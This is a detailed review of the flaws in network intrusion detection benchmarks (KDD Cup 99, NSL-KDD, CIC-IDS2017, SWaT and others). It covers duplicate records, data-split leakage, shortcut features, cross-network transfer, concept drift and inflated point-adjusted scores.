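For the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, Stolfo and colleagues converted the recordings into about 4.9 million training records and 311,000 test records. Each record describes one connection with 41 features and a label, either "normal" or the name of an attack. Some features are basic facts, such as the connection's duration and protocol. Others, such as the number of failed logins, come from the contents of the packets, so a network sensor cannot compute them when the connection is encrypted. The rest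 describe recent traffic, for example how many connections went to the same computer in the past two seconds.

### What the cleaning fixed

*A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. Most of the duplicates were attacks, because a flood of traffic produces thousands of identical records. Removing them from the training file eliminated 93% of the attack records but only 16% of the normal ones.

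Duplicate records can distort a score in either direction. Two kinds of flood attack made up more than 71% of the test file, so a classifier that recognised both would score well even if it missed every subtler attack. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, scored only 65%, largely because it misclassified one of the most common records.

The original data was also too easy. Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier three times each, using samples of 50,000 training records. All 21 models correctly classified the same 98% of records in the full training file and the same 87% in the test file. To make the benchmark harder, the researchers removed duplicates and oversampled the records that some of the models had got wrong. The result, NSL-KDD, has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records. A harder test file contains only the 11,850 test records that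 at least one of the 21 models misclassified.

This selection makes it easier to tell classifiers apart, but it also lowers their scores. Records that all 21 models classified correctly made up 83% of the test file after duplicates were removed, but only 47% after the resampling. A classifier that got all of these easy records right and half of the others would have an accuracy of about 92% before the resampling and 74% after it, and neither figure is an estimate of its accuracy on a real network.

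Removing duplicates can also hide errors that matter to an operator. If a detector wrongly flags a harmless connection that occurs 10,000 times a day, it raises 10,000 false alarms. In NSL-KDD, 10,000 identical records would count as one mistake at most.

Cleaning the data could not make the simulated traffic more realistic. Tavallaee and colleagues acknowledged that NSL-KDD "may not be a perfect representative of existing real networks", but recommended it because few public datasets were available.

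### What the two files contain

The labels fall into four groups of attacks. Denial-of-service (DoS) attacks overload a computer or service, and probes scan a network for weaknesses. In a remote-to-local (R2L) attack, an outsider gains access to a machine, for example by guessing a password. In a user-to-root (U2R) attack, someone with an ordinary account gains an administrator's powers. Silva, Vilas Boas and de Figueiredo (2026), in *Evaluation of AutoML Frameworks for IDS under Imbalanced Data Conditions*, give these counts:

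| Group | Training file | Share | Test file | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67,343 | 53.5% | 9,711 | 43.1% |
| DoS | 45,927 | 36.5% | 7,458 | 33.1% |
| Probe | 11,656 | 9.3% | 2,421 | 10.7% |
| R2L | 995 | 0.8% | 2,754 | 12.2% |
| U2R | 52 | 0.04% | 200 | 0.9% |

More than half of the NSL-KDD test records are attacks. *Improving the Reliability of Network Intrusion Detection Systems through Dataset Integration* (2021) points out that a real network would have a much less even balance between attacks and normal traffic.

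The test file also contains types of attack that the training file lacks. Tavallaee and colleagues count 14 such types in the KDD data, while *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) counts 17. The 2008 paper reports that the new types made up 63% of R2L records and 189 of 228 U2R records in the original test file, but less than 3% of DoS records. The exact shares in NSL-KDD will differ because of the cleaning. A detector that recognises only familiar attacks would therefore do worst on R2L and U2R, the groups in which an intruder gains access or control.

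### Why a random split gives about 99%

A researcher can test a classifier on the official test file or on a random part of the training file. Tavallaee and colleagues found that many papers on the original KDD data used part of the training file, and that even very simple methods then reached about 98%.

Much of the difference comes from the mix of attacks. A detector that labels every R2L and U2R attack as normal but makes no other mistakes would have an accuracy of about 99.2% on a random part of the NSL-KDD training file, where these attacks are very rare. On the official test file, its accuracy would be 86.9%, although it would miss every R2L and U2R attack in both tests.

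New attack types lower the official score further. A random split puts nearly every attack type in both the training and test data, but the official test file includes types that are missing from the training file. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) trained a random forest on the full training file and tested it on 2,000 records from the official test file. The model detected 76.4% of attacks of familiar types but only 26.3% of attacks of new types.

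A random split can also put near-copies of the same record in both the training and test data. One scan or flood produces many similar connections, and Tavallaee and colleagues removed only identical records. Oversampling, which creates extra examples of rare attacks, can make this problem worse. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that oversampling before the split puts near-duplicates of test records into the training data.

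Even without duplicates, the test file was harder for the 21 models than the original training file. The share of distinct records that all 21 models classified correctly was 93.8% in the original training file and 83.4% in the test file. These figures are not average accuracies, but they compare the same models on both files.

Recent scores vary even more. Silva and colleagues tried nine AutoML tools, which choose and tune a model automatically, and got accuracies from 71% to 82% on the official test file. Osco's (2025) *Detección de intrusiones en redes mediante algoritmos de aprendizaje automático* reports accuracies close to 99% for two tree-based models on NSL-KDD, and cites an earlier random forest that reached 99.8% with oversampling. Such figures may not be comparable with a score of 80%, depending on which file the test records came from and whether the oversampling came before the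 split.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* found that common ways of splitting datasets newer than NSL-KDD also leak information from the test data into training and raise scores.

### Rare attacks disappear in the average

A detector can have a good average score on the official test file and still fail to detect rare attacks. Silva and colleagues report both macro-F1, which counts each group equally, and weighted F1, which counts each group in proportion to its size.

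| AutoML tool | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCaret | 82% | 80% | 66% |
| AutoGluon | 78% | 74% | 55% |
| H2O AutoML | 76% | 72% | 52% |
| FLAML | 73% | 69% | 48% |

The imaginary detector that misses every R2L and U2R attack would have an accuracy of 87% and a macro-F1 of 57% on this file, so a macro-F1 in the fifties doesn't show that a detector finds any of these attacks. Silva and colleagues also cite a hand-built random forest with an accuracy of 90% and a macro-F1 of 71%, which suggests that careful design can help, though a large gap remains between the two scores.

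Tests by Severo and colleagues show that a detector can find most new types of attack but still miss most of those in one group. They gave records to Gemini 3.6 Flash, a language model, with one to eight labelled examples of each group. It found 68% to 72% of all attacks of new types, but at most 7% of the new R2L attacks. Another model, Jev, found 72% to 75% of the new attacks overall and 15% to 26% of the new R2L attacks.

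U2R scores are also statistically uncertain because the test file contains so few examples. If a detector finds half of the 200 attacks, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. Osco counts only 67 U2R attacks in the same file, which would raise the margin to about 12 points. Both counts have the same combined total of R2L and U2R records, so the studies probably assign some attack types to different groups. Two papers may therefore report U2R recall for different sets of attacks.

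### How realistic was the simulation?

In *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, Haines, Rossey and Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory describe both the background traffic and the attacks in their data as realistic. McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that the laboratory had published no evidence that the background traffic would cause the same false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry malformed packets and accidental floods from faulty software, which can look like attacks, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included them.

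The simulated network also had suspiciously little traffic. The simulated base supposedly had hundreds of workstations, but on four days that McHugh checked, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits per second. More traffic would normally mean more false alarms. The low rate may also make some attacks easier to find with the KDD features, since a burst of connections within two seconds stands out more when there is little other traffic.

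McHugh also criticised the choice of attacks. Each of the four groups contained between 34 and 114 attacks, even though probes were by far the most common kind in practice. Most attacks targeted a handful of machines, and 45 of them targeted the same one. A detector that watched only those machines could have reduced its false alarms without being any better at recognising attacks.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, looked for accidental clues in the laboratory's recordings from the following year. They built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It read one byte from the packet that opens each connection and raised an alarm if it had not seen that value in training. The version that read a byte of the sender's address found 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which was competitive with the best systems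 in the official evaluation.

When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, the same detector found no attacks. The simulated training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. The university server received traffic from 24,924 addresses, and new ones kept appearing. Many of the simulated attack packets could also be identified by the counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. It was one lower than in normal traffic, probably because the laboratory generated the attack packets on a different machine.

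More sophisticated detectors also relied on such clues. One that learned rules about connections found 87 attacks in the simulated traffic but only 30 after Mahoney and Chan added real traffic. They judged that 49 of the 87 detections and 25 of the 30 had a plausible basis, such as suspicious contents. Most of the lost detections had therefore depended on quirks of the simulation.

These results do not apply directly to NSL-KDD, because Mahoney and Chan studied the 1999 recordings and the KDD records come from 1998. Tavallaee and colleagues add that the 41 features include none of the clues that Mahoney and Chan found. This is a good answer to the concern that a classifier could exploit addresses or packet counters, but not to McHugh's objection that nobody had checked the background traffic for false alarms. Tavallaee and colleagues accept that some of the problems McHugh described remain.

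### The case for using it anyway

Severo and colleagues agree that NSL-KDD does not reflect today's traffic, but they use it for controlled comparisons because it has fixed training and test files, many earlier results, and a clear division between familiar and new types of attack. Realistic traffic matters less when comparing two methods on the same data.

Their own results show what such a comparison can offer. An isolation forest, which learned only from normal records, faced the same 2,000 test records as the random forest and the two pretrained models. The pretrained models received just five labelled examples, one for each group:

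| Detector | Precision | Recall on familiar attacks | Recall on new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, full training file | 97.1% | 76.4% | 26.3% |
| Isolation forest, normal records only | 97.4% | 64.3% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, five examples | 94.2% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Jev, five examples | 95.3% | 79.0% | 74.7% |

The isolation forest had almost the same precision as the random forest, and it found fewer familiar attacks but more than twice as many new ones. This fits the usual argument for learning normal behaviour instead of labelled attacks. The comparison is not conclusive, because Severo and colleagues did not tune each detector's threshold. The random forest had a slightly larger area under the ROC curve, 0.964 against 0.945, so it might have found many of the attacks it missed if its threshold had been lower.

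The pretrained models' results warrant more caution. NSL-KDD has been public since 2009, and many papers describe its attacks. A model trained on text from the internet may have learned about attack types that are absent from the official training file, so those attacks would be less new to it than they seem. Jev also took about 0.3 seconds per record and Gemini at least two seconds, so they could serve only as a slow stage on a busy network.

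A shared dataset makes results comparable only if researchers use it in the same way, but they often choose different splits, features or attack groups. Engen, Vincent and Phalp noted in *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set* that published findings disagreed even on the older KDD data. The NSL-KDD files are also harder to obtain than they were. The University of New Brunswick, where Tavallaee and colleagues created the dataset, now lists it as unavailable, and Fraunhofer FKIE points readers to an unofficial copy.

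Some researchers therefore give NSL-KDD a minor role. *BARS* (2026), a study of how to choose features that reduce false alarms, reports its NSL-KDD results in an appendix and draws no general conclusions from them. Each method has only one score on the fixed test file, too few for the statistical comparison that the study makes on two newer datasets. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* advises researchers to justify using NSL-KDD instead of choosing it by default.

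### How common it still is

NSL-KDD may be rare in leading security research but common elsewhere. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) examined 45 relevant papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. Three used NSL-KDD and one used the original KDD data, while 29% used CIC-IDS2017, a newer dataset. Other surveys rank the two KDD datasets as the most popular, but they go back as far as 2008 and include less selective publications.

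Goldschmidt and Chudá give no separate count for papers on 5G, power grids or industrial plants, but NSL-KDD scores still appear in 5G research. *Hybrid Deep Learning-Federated Learning Powered Intrusion Detection System* (Baidar, Maric and Abbas, 2025), a paper on 5G security, cites a deep-learning model with an accuracy of 97.9% on NSL-KDD. The same model scored 90.0% on the newer UNSW-NB15 dataset and 76.5% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which is newer still. Baidar and colleagues tested their own detector on UNSW-NB15.

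NSL-KDD lacks much of the data that a detector in any of the three sectors would need to examine. Its 41 features include no radio measurements, sensor readings or commands to industrial equipment. A classifier's success at recognising a password-guessing attack on a simulated office computer does not show that it can recognise a forged command to a circuit breaker.

### Which claims a score can support

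NSL-KDD is best used for narrow comparisons, such as whether one classifier detects more R2L attacks than another at the same false-positive rate. Both classifiers should be trained on the official training file and tested on the official test file, with their thresholds fixed before testing. Small improvements on earlier results mean little, because researchers have used the same test file since 2009 and may have kept some designs only because they happen to suit it.

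An operator cannot use an NSL-KDD score to estimate how many alarms to expect each day, because the records have no time stamps and their frequencies no longer match even those in the simulated traffic. The high share of attacks in the data also makes precision look far better than it would be in practice. The fully trained random forest in *Jev-IDS* had a precision of 97.1%, but it wrongly flagged about 21 of 874 normal records, or 2.4%. If only one record in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision below 3%.

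A poor result may be more informative than a good one. If a detector misses three-quarters of the new attack types in a small, orderly simulation, an operator has little reason to expect it to find more on a busy network. A good result only justifies testing the detector on more realistic traffic.

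## Does a detector trained on one network work on another, or a year later?

A detector that does well on traffic from one network can fail on another. In three recent studies, detectors that scored above 0.95 on their own dataset scored between 0.09 and 0.78 on a different one. These detectors did transfer poorly, but part of the drop appears only because their scores on their own datasets were too high.

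*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, examined why few operators used learned intrusion detectors despite years of research, even though machine learning had succeeded at filtering spam and recommending products. Sommer and Paxson argued that learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but a detector trained only on normal traffic has to treat everything else as suspect. That works only if the training data cover all normal behaviour, a "closed world" assumption that real networks don't meet.

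Sommer and Paxson gave other reasons. Errors do more harm than a bad product recommendation does, traffic varies widely even within one network, and good test data are scarce. An operator also can't tell what an alarm means just from knowing that something is unusual. They recommended continuing to use machine learning, but aiming it at a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and finding out why a detector works.

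Goldschmidt and Chudá argue that each network has its own users, layout and internet provider, so an attack with identical settings can leave different traces on two networks. A classifier trained on labelled attacks might work better on a new network than a detector trained only on normal data, because it only has to recognise familiar attacks. Most published transfer tests use classifiers, so they are fairly favourable to machine learning.

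### Scores on a second network

Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti built XeNIDS, a framework for testing detectors across networks, in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022). They showed that combining datasets can teach a detector more kinds of attack without new labelling, and that testing across networks reveals risks that testing on a single dataset misses. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) reports that when Cantone and colleagues (2024) trained four classifiers on one office-network dataset and tested them on three others, near-perfect scores fell to the level of chance.

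Three studies from 2026 give more detail:

| Training data | Test data | Models and measure | Home score | Score on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest, F1 | 0.997 | 0.776 |
| UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Random forest, accuracy | 0.951 | 0.381 |
| TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Random forest, accuracy | 0.998 | 0.395 |
| Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | Four small models, F1 | 0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
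| Edge-IIoTset | WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | Four small models, F1 | 0.97 | 0.09–0.13 |

The first row comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, by João Campos. This should be the easiest of the five transfers, since the two datasets have the same features and use largely the same attack tools. The random forest found 68% of the attacks in the newer dataset, and XGBoost found 24%. The reported scores imply that the random forest also wrongly flagged about 11% of normal flows, compared with about 0.1% for XGBoost.

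The random forest's precision was 90%, but Campos had discarded most of the normal traffic in CIC-IDS2018, so attacks made up 58% of the flows. If one flow in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.6%. When the models were trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, the random forest's F1 score was 0.459 and XGBoost's was 0.274.

*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, because UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT share only seven features, including duration, protocol and byte counts. The random forest did worse than guessing. Its scores on TON_IoT imply that it flagged about 62% of normal records but only 38% of attacks.

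The apparent exception was logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, which reached 78% accuracy on TON_IoT by labelling almost every record as an attack. About 78% of the test records were attacks. An operator who installed it would get an alarm for nearly every normal connection.

Hossain and colleagues used all available features to test detectors on the network they were trained on, but only seven to test them on a different network. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from the missing features rather than the change of network. A same-network test with those seven features would have separated the two effects.

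Hakim and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 16 features throughout. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on traffic from an industrial testbed, then tested them on two other sets of industrial and device traffic. On Gotham, the best model found 61% of attacks but flagged about a third of normal traffic. On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, the decision tree had the best F1 score. It found 98% of attacks but also flagged about 99% of normal traffic. Its precision was 7.2%, about the same as flagging traffic at random, since 7.3% of the traffic was attacks.

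Hakim and colleagues also report scores on "balanced" samples, where the order reversed and Gotham looked harder than WUSTL-IIoT-2021. However, the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that attacks made up about 10% of the balanced Gotham sample and 37% of the balanced WUSTL-IIoT-2021 sample. That difference probably explains much of the reversal.

Detectors trained only on normal data also have trouble when moved to a new network. Campos, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) found that four methods trained without attack labels did well when tested on the same dataset they were trained on, either CIC-IDS2017 or CIC-IDS2018, but did worse on the other one.

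### What raises the home score and what lowers the other one

Several causes widen the gap between the two scores, and only some of them mean that a detector gets worse when it moves:

| Cause | Effect on the home score | Effect on the score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits of related flows | Raises it | None |
| Shortcuts | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Labelling and extraction errors | Little in random splits, lowers it in stricter tests | Probably lowers it |
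| Different feature definitions | None | Lowers it |
| Different normal traffic | None | Lowers it, often through false alarms |

As with NSL-KDD, a random split can put near-copies of the same records in both the training and test data. It can also train a detector on Thursday's traffic and then test it on Wednesday's. Campos held out whole attack campaigns, or whole days where the data did not identify campaigns. The best F1 score on CIC-IDS2017 then fell from 0.997 to 0.596, even though the detectors were trained and tested on the same network.

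The random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 had an F1 score of 0.776 on CIC-IDS2018. One trained on CIC-IDS2018 itself scored 0.767 when Campos held out whole campaigns, so the random forest's apparent loss from transfer disappeared under this stricter test. The comparison is a little unfair to the model trained on CIC-IDS2018, because some held-out days contained attack tools it had never seen. XGBoost still did worse after transfer, scoring 0.381 when trained on CIC-IDS2017 and 0.580 when trained on CIC-IDS2018.

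A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to how attacks work. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, found several in a dataset of traffic from connected devices. Excluding one category of attack, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows. The dataset's creators had also recorded each type of attack in its own period, so a detector could infer the label from the date.

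Roy and Minu put each recording entirely in either the training or the test data, so that near-copies could not appear in both. The tree-based model LightGBM reached a macro-F1 of 92.6% using only the behaviour of flows, such as their sizes and timing. Adding time stamps raised this to 99.3%. The model could still use time stamps as a shortcut because the test recordings of each attack came from the same period as its training recordings.

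The destination port is a common shortcut. A port number identifies which program should receive a connection, and a scripted attack may always use the same one. Hakim and colleagues credit Engelen and colleagues (2021) with showing that this number alone could give high accuracy on a popular benchmark. To avoid the problem, Hakim and colleagues replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories, including "no port", but the models then relied on the categories. The decision tree's most influential feature was "no port", which applied to 40.5% of attack traffic in the training data but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

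Removing every feature that a detector might use as a shortcut can also make it miss real attacks, because some of those features, such as ports, are useful evidence. In Roy and Minu's tests, removing ports and protocol details cut detection of DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through name lookups, from 28% to zero.

Training a small decision tree on one identifying field at a time can reveal some shortcuts before anyone trains a full detector. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) did this in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, using recordings of 15 applications on a 5G network. With a random split, the server address alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.999, and the name of the recording alone gave 0.983. When the researchers never split a recording between training and test data, the score from the name fell to zero, and a neural network's score fell from 0.992 to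 0.567. Some applications had only one or two recordings, so under the stricter split the network sometimes also had to classify an application that was absent from its training data.

CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the packets in CIC-IDS2017 into flow records, cut some connections in the wrong places, and some records are mislabeled. Cutting a connection in two produces a second record with a misleading length and no opening packets. Roy and Minu report that audits by Engelen and colleagues and others also found labels that depended on the attacker's address and the time of recording. Labeling flows this way can mark a harmless flow as an attack.

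A random split largely conceals these errors because they occur in both the training and test data. Campos's random forest scored 0.997 on the flawed version. With held-out campaigns, the best F1 score was 0.596 on the original and 0.949 on CNS-IDS2017, a version that other researchers had reprocessed and relabelled. This suggests that bad data made the detectors look worse in the strict test than they were. However, the corrected version also has more features, and Campos kept only its successful attacks, which may be easier to recognise.

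Datasets often define traffic features in incompatible ways. Goldschmidt and Chudá found that some provide 10 to 15 features and others more than 100. In the industrial tests, Edge-IIoTset describes single packets, while WUSTL-IIoT-2021 describes flows and leaves out the flags that mark the start and end of a connection. Hakim and colleagues filled the missing values with zeros, so the models received records unlike any in their training data, even where the underlying traffic was similar.

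Researchers have proposed a standard set of 43 flow features, and datasets converted to it make it easier to test whether a detector trained on one network works on another. Campos could not use these standardised datasets because they merge all flows into one file without preserving the boundaries in time. Without those boundaries, a detector can't be strictly tested even on the network it was trained on.

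Normal traffic differs between networks, so a detector may recognise an attack on the new network but also flag harmless activity that its old network lacked. This cause is the closest to Sommer and Paxson's argument and the hardest to measure separately. The high false-positive rates in all three studies are consistent with this explanation, but shortcuts and mismatched features could produce the same errors.

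### When the same network changes

Normal traffic also changes over time. Suppose a company's detector wrongly flags 0.1% of normal flows, and the company then moves its backups to a new provider. If the backups make up 2% of normal flows and the detector flags them all, the false-positive rate rises to about 2.1%. That means about 21 times as many false alarms, even though the detector and the attacks have not changed.

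Researchers call such changes concept drift. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, describe it with the formula

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ stands for the features of a flow and $y$ for its label, "normal" or "attack". In the backup example, $P(x)$ changes because the network carries a new kind of traffic. $P(y \mid x)$ changes when the same traffic takes on a new meaning. A remote login by a contractor is normal until the contract ends, after which an identical login may be an intrusion.

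Checking a detector's outputs against correct labels would reveal either change, but people have to supply those labels. As Zha and colleagues point out, analysts who examine enough traffic to label it will probably notice the drift themselves. Their system, DriftXpert, therefore looks for drift without labels. It uses the detector's inner layers to turn each flow into a short list of numbers and groups these lists into clusters. At regular intervals, it checks whether an unusual share of recent traffic lies far from the clusters and, if so, starts an update.

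This method can detect new kinds of traffic, but not a change only in what traffic means, because the contractor's login would fall in the same cluster as before. Distance also doesn't show whether new traffic is harmless, so a sudden increase in outliers might come from a software update or an attack.

Retraining a detector only on recent traffic may make it forget older attacks, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Keeping the old training data would help, but traffic records take up space and contain private information. DriftXpert instead keeps the new model's internal outputs close to the old model's, blends the two models' weights and leaves some weights unchanged.

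If an intruder was already active last month, a normal-only detector retrained on that month's traffic may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal. Operators therefore need some assurance that the network is clean before they record a new baseline.

Labelling data is usually a greater burden than computing time. In Hakim and colleagues' tests, training took between 0.2 and 85 seconds, while the most successful adaptation needed 14,805 labelled examples. Active learning can reduce this work by having an analyst label only the items the system selects. The survey *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites INSOMNIA, a system that updates its model this way. After any retraining, an operator should measure the false-positive rate again, because the old alarm threshold may no longer fit the alarm budget.

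How quickly a detector goes out of date depends on the network and on what the detector has learned. Sharma and colleagues used four weeks of traffic from the Czech research network to train a model that recognises categories of online service. Training on the earlier flows and testing on the later ones gave a macro-F1 of 0.781, the same as a random split. In a similar test on the 5G recordings, which span five months, an older method fell from 0.996 to 0.255. But those recordings covered different applications at different times, so the drop exaggerates the effect of time. Neither experiment used a full year of data from one network.

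### Is it enough to fit one site?

An operator could reasonably reply that a detector only has to work on the operator's own network, so poor results elsewhere matter to a vendor that ships a ready-trained model but not to a plant that trains its own. The Czech results partly support this. The model's performance did not decline over time, and it did equally well on computers whose traffic was absent from the training data.

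When Sharma and colleagues tested the model only on servers that were not in its training data, macro-F1 fell from 0.780 to 0.588. New servers appear on most networks, so a model can encounter unfamiliar traffic even at the site where it was trained. The drop might be smaller for attack detection, since a server's identity is a better clue to which service it provides than to whether a connection is malicious. The data also contained equal numbers of flows from each category every day, which may have hidden some of the natural change over the month.

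For attacks, the best evidence for local training is Campos's F1 score of 0.949 on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data. On the network where it had trained, the detector found 91% of attack flows from campaigns it had not seen. Its false-positive rate was about 0.3%, which would cause more than 250,000 false alarms a day at 1,000 flows per second. Local training does not guarantee a good result, since the best score with held-out campaigns on CIC-IDS2018 was only 0.767.

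A cheaper option is to adapt an existing detector with a small local sample. Hakim and colleagues tried this with labelled traffic from Gotham and measured F1 on the other half of the data:

| Model | No local data | 2,961 local examples | 14,805 local examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.170 | No improvement | 0.638 |
| LSTM | about 0.28 | 0.585 | 0.429 |
| Simple neural network | 0.264 | Little change | 0.289 |
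| Convolutional network | about 0.19 | No improvement | No improvement |

The decision tree improved most, but only with the largest sample. The LSTM improved at first, then got worse with more local data. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers retrained the tree on its old data plus the new sample but trained the neural networks further on the new sample alone. Even the best result was far below the score of 0.97 on the original network.

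Most sites also lack recorded attacks to train on. An operator could borrow attacks from other datasets, as XeNIDS allows, and combine them with local normal traffic. This may create a new shortcut, since all the attacks would come from other networks and all the normal traffic from the local one. A classifier could get a perfect score by telling the networks apart. Training on local normal traffic alone avoids this, but the operator would still need staged attacks to measure how many the detector catches.

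### Do pre-trained traffic models transfer better?

Language models learn general patterns from large amounts of text before being trained for a particular task. Since about 2022, researchers have tried the same approach with network traffic. A model first learns to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled packets, then trains on labelled examples. If it learned general properties of traffic, it should adapt more easily to a new network.

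Stricter tests produced much lower accuracy than the early results. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) re-examined models with reported accuracies of up to 98% on encrypted traffic. Most earlier studies had split data by packet, so packets from one connection could appear in both training and testing. Such packets share port numbers and have closely related counters, which let a model match them without recognising the application. When Zhao and colleagues put all packets from each connection in either training or testing, accuracy on a task with 120 websites barely reached 40%. A simple classifier did better than all the pre-trained models.

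Even when each connection is kept whole, the same computer can appear in both the training and test data. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, also split the data by the computer that opened each connection. On a dataset of application traffic, some of it sent through a VPN, macro-F1 fell from 78.3% to 23.2% for the pre-trained model YaTC, from 72.6% to 23.6% for NetMamba, another pre-trained model, and from 50.2% to 18.9% for a simple linear classifier. The pre-trained models' lead over the linear classifier shrank from more than 20 points to less than five.

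*Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. In their main public comparisons, the researchers kept connections whole and hid addresses and ports from every model. Their model, AlignTraffic, beat simple classifiers by 6 to 31 points of macro-F1 on four tasks. They then trained it on traffic from one region of China and tested it in two cities without retraining. It scored 96.1% in Beijing and 88.7% in Xi'an, compared with 95.4% and 84.0% for an existing industrial model. The small difference in Beijing suggests that this transfer was easy for any good model, but the larger one in Xi'an is evidence that pre-training helps.

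AlignTraffic relies heavily on information that encryption leaves visible. Scrambling the contents of the first of five packets cut its accuracy on one task from 90% to 61%, while scrambling the other four lowered it by only one point. On single packets from the same dataset, it scored 25%, compared with 64% for a simple classifier. Inference takes 63 milliseconds, more than three times as long as with an earlier pre-trained model, so on a busy network it could serve only as a slow stage in a larger system.

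*Traffic-MoE* (2026) reports that another pre-trained model outperformed the next best by 32% to 60% on traffic from a later period, where several competitors degraded badly. This is an encouraging sign that the model resists drift, but a large lead over models that failed does not show that it is accurate enough to use.

Most of these experiments identify applications or websites rather than attacks. Yu and colleagues also tested USTC-TFC, a dataset of malware and ordinary applications, which is closer to intrusion detection. When they separated the computers that opened the connections, YaTC's macro-F1 fell from 99.1% to 75.2% and NetMamba's from 98.7% to 75.4%. The linear classifier, which had no pre-training, scored 74.1%.

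## Do detectors for industrial plants work outside the simulator and the testbed?

Industrial plants should suit anomaly detectors better than office networks do. Sensors report at fixed intervals and machines repeat the same operations, so normal behaviour is more regular. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, cite published detection rates above 99%. But most of the evidence comes from simulators and small testbeds. Researchers recently compared detectors using the same simulated attacks on a simulator and on recordings from a real facility. Neural networks flagged very little in the real recordings, where simple statistical methods did much better.

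### Three testbeds and an imaginary plant

Much of the research uses a few public datasets. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) and WADI (Water Distribution) come from scaled-down water systems with real pumps, valves and controllers. HAI comes from real control equipment connected to a simulation of power generation. For each dataset, researchers recorded normal operation, then attacked the system themselves. In one SWaT attack, they forced a valve open when it should have been closed, so that a tank overflowed.

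Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, and Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, give these figures:

| Dataset | Variables | Attacks | Share of test readings under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 | 41 | 12% |
| WADI | 123 | 15 | 6% |
| HAI | 86 | 50 | 4% |

The Tennessee Eastman process, published in 1993, is a simulation of a fictitious chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 variables that a controller can change. Companies rarely publish data from real chemical plants, so researchers have tested detectors on this simulation for nearly three decades.

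### How one alarm can earn credit for a whole attack

An attack on a plant may last for hundreds of readings. Many researchers score detectors with point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to make an operator look.

Suppose a recording has 100 readings and a single attack covers 20 of them. A detector flags one reading during the attack and two normal readings:

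| Scoring method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading separately | 33% | 5% | 0.09 |
| Point adjustment | 91% | 100% | 0.95 |

The detector raised the same three alarms in both rows, and two of them were false. Point adjustment counts the one correct alarm as 20 but leaves the false alarms at two, so precision rises along with recall.

A detector that guesses at random can exploit this. If it flags each reading with probability $p$, its chance of hitting an attack of $L$ readings at least once is

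$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ = 1% and $L$ = 500, that chance is 99.3%. If attacks cover 5% of the recording, the random detector has a precision of about 84% and an F1 score of 0.91 after point adjustment. Without the adjustment, its F1 score is 0.02.

Attacks and other anomalies in the common benchmarks generally last 100 to 5,000 readings, long enough for this to work. Kim and colleagues found that random scores beat most of the leading methods under point adjustment. In published results on SWaT, methods that scored higher with the adjustment tended to score lower without it (correlation −0.59).

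Kim and colleagues also tested an untrained neural network with random weights. Its output stays close to zero, so its reconstruction error is roughly the size of the input, and a sensor pushed to an extreme value gets a high score. Without the adjustment, most trained models did little or no better than this network.

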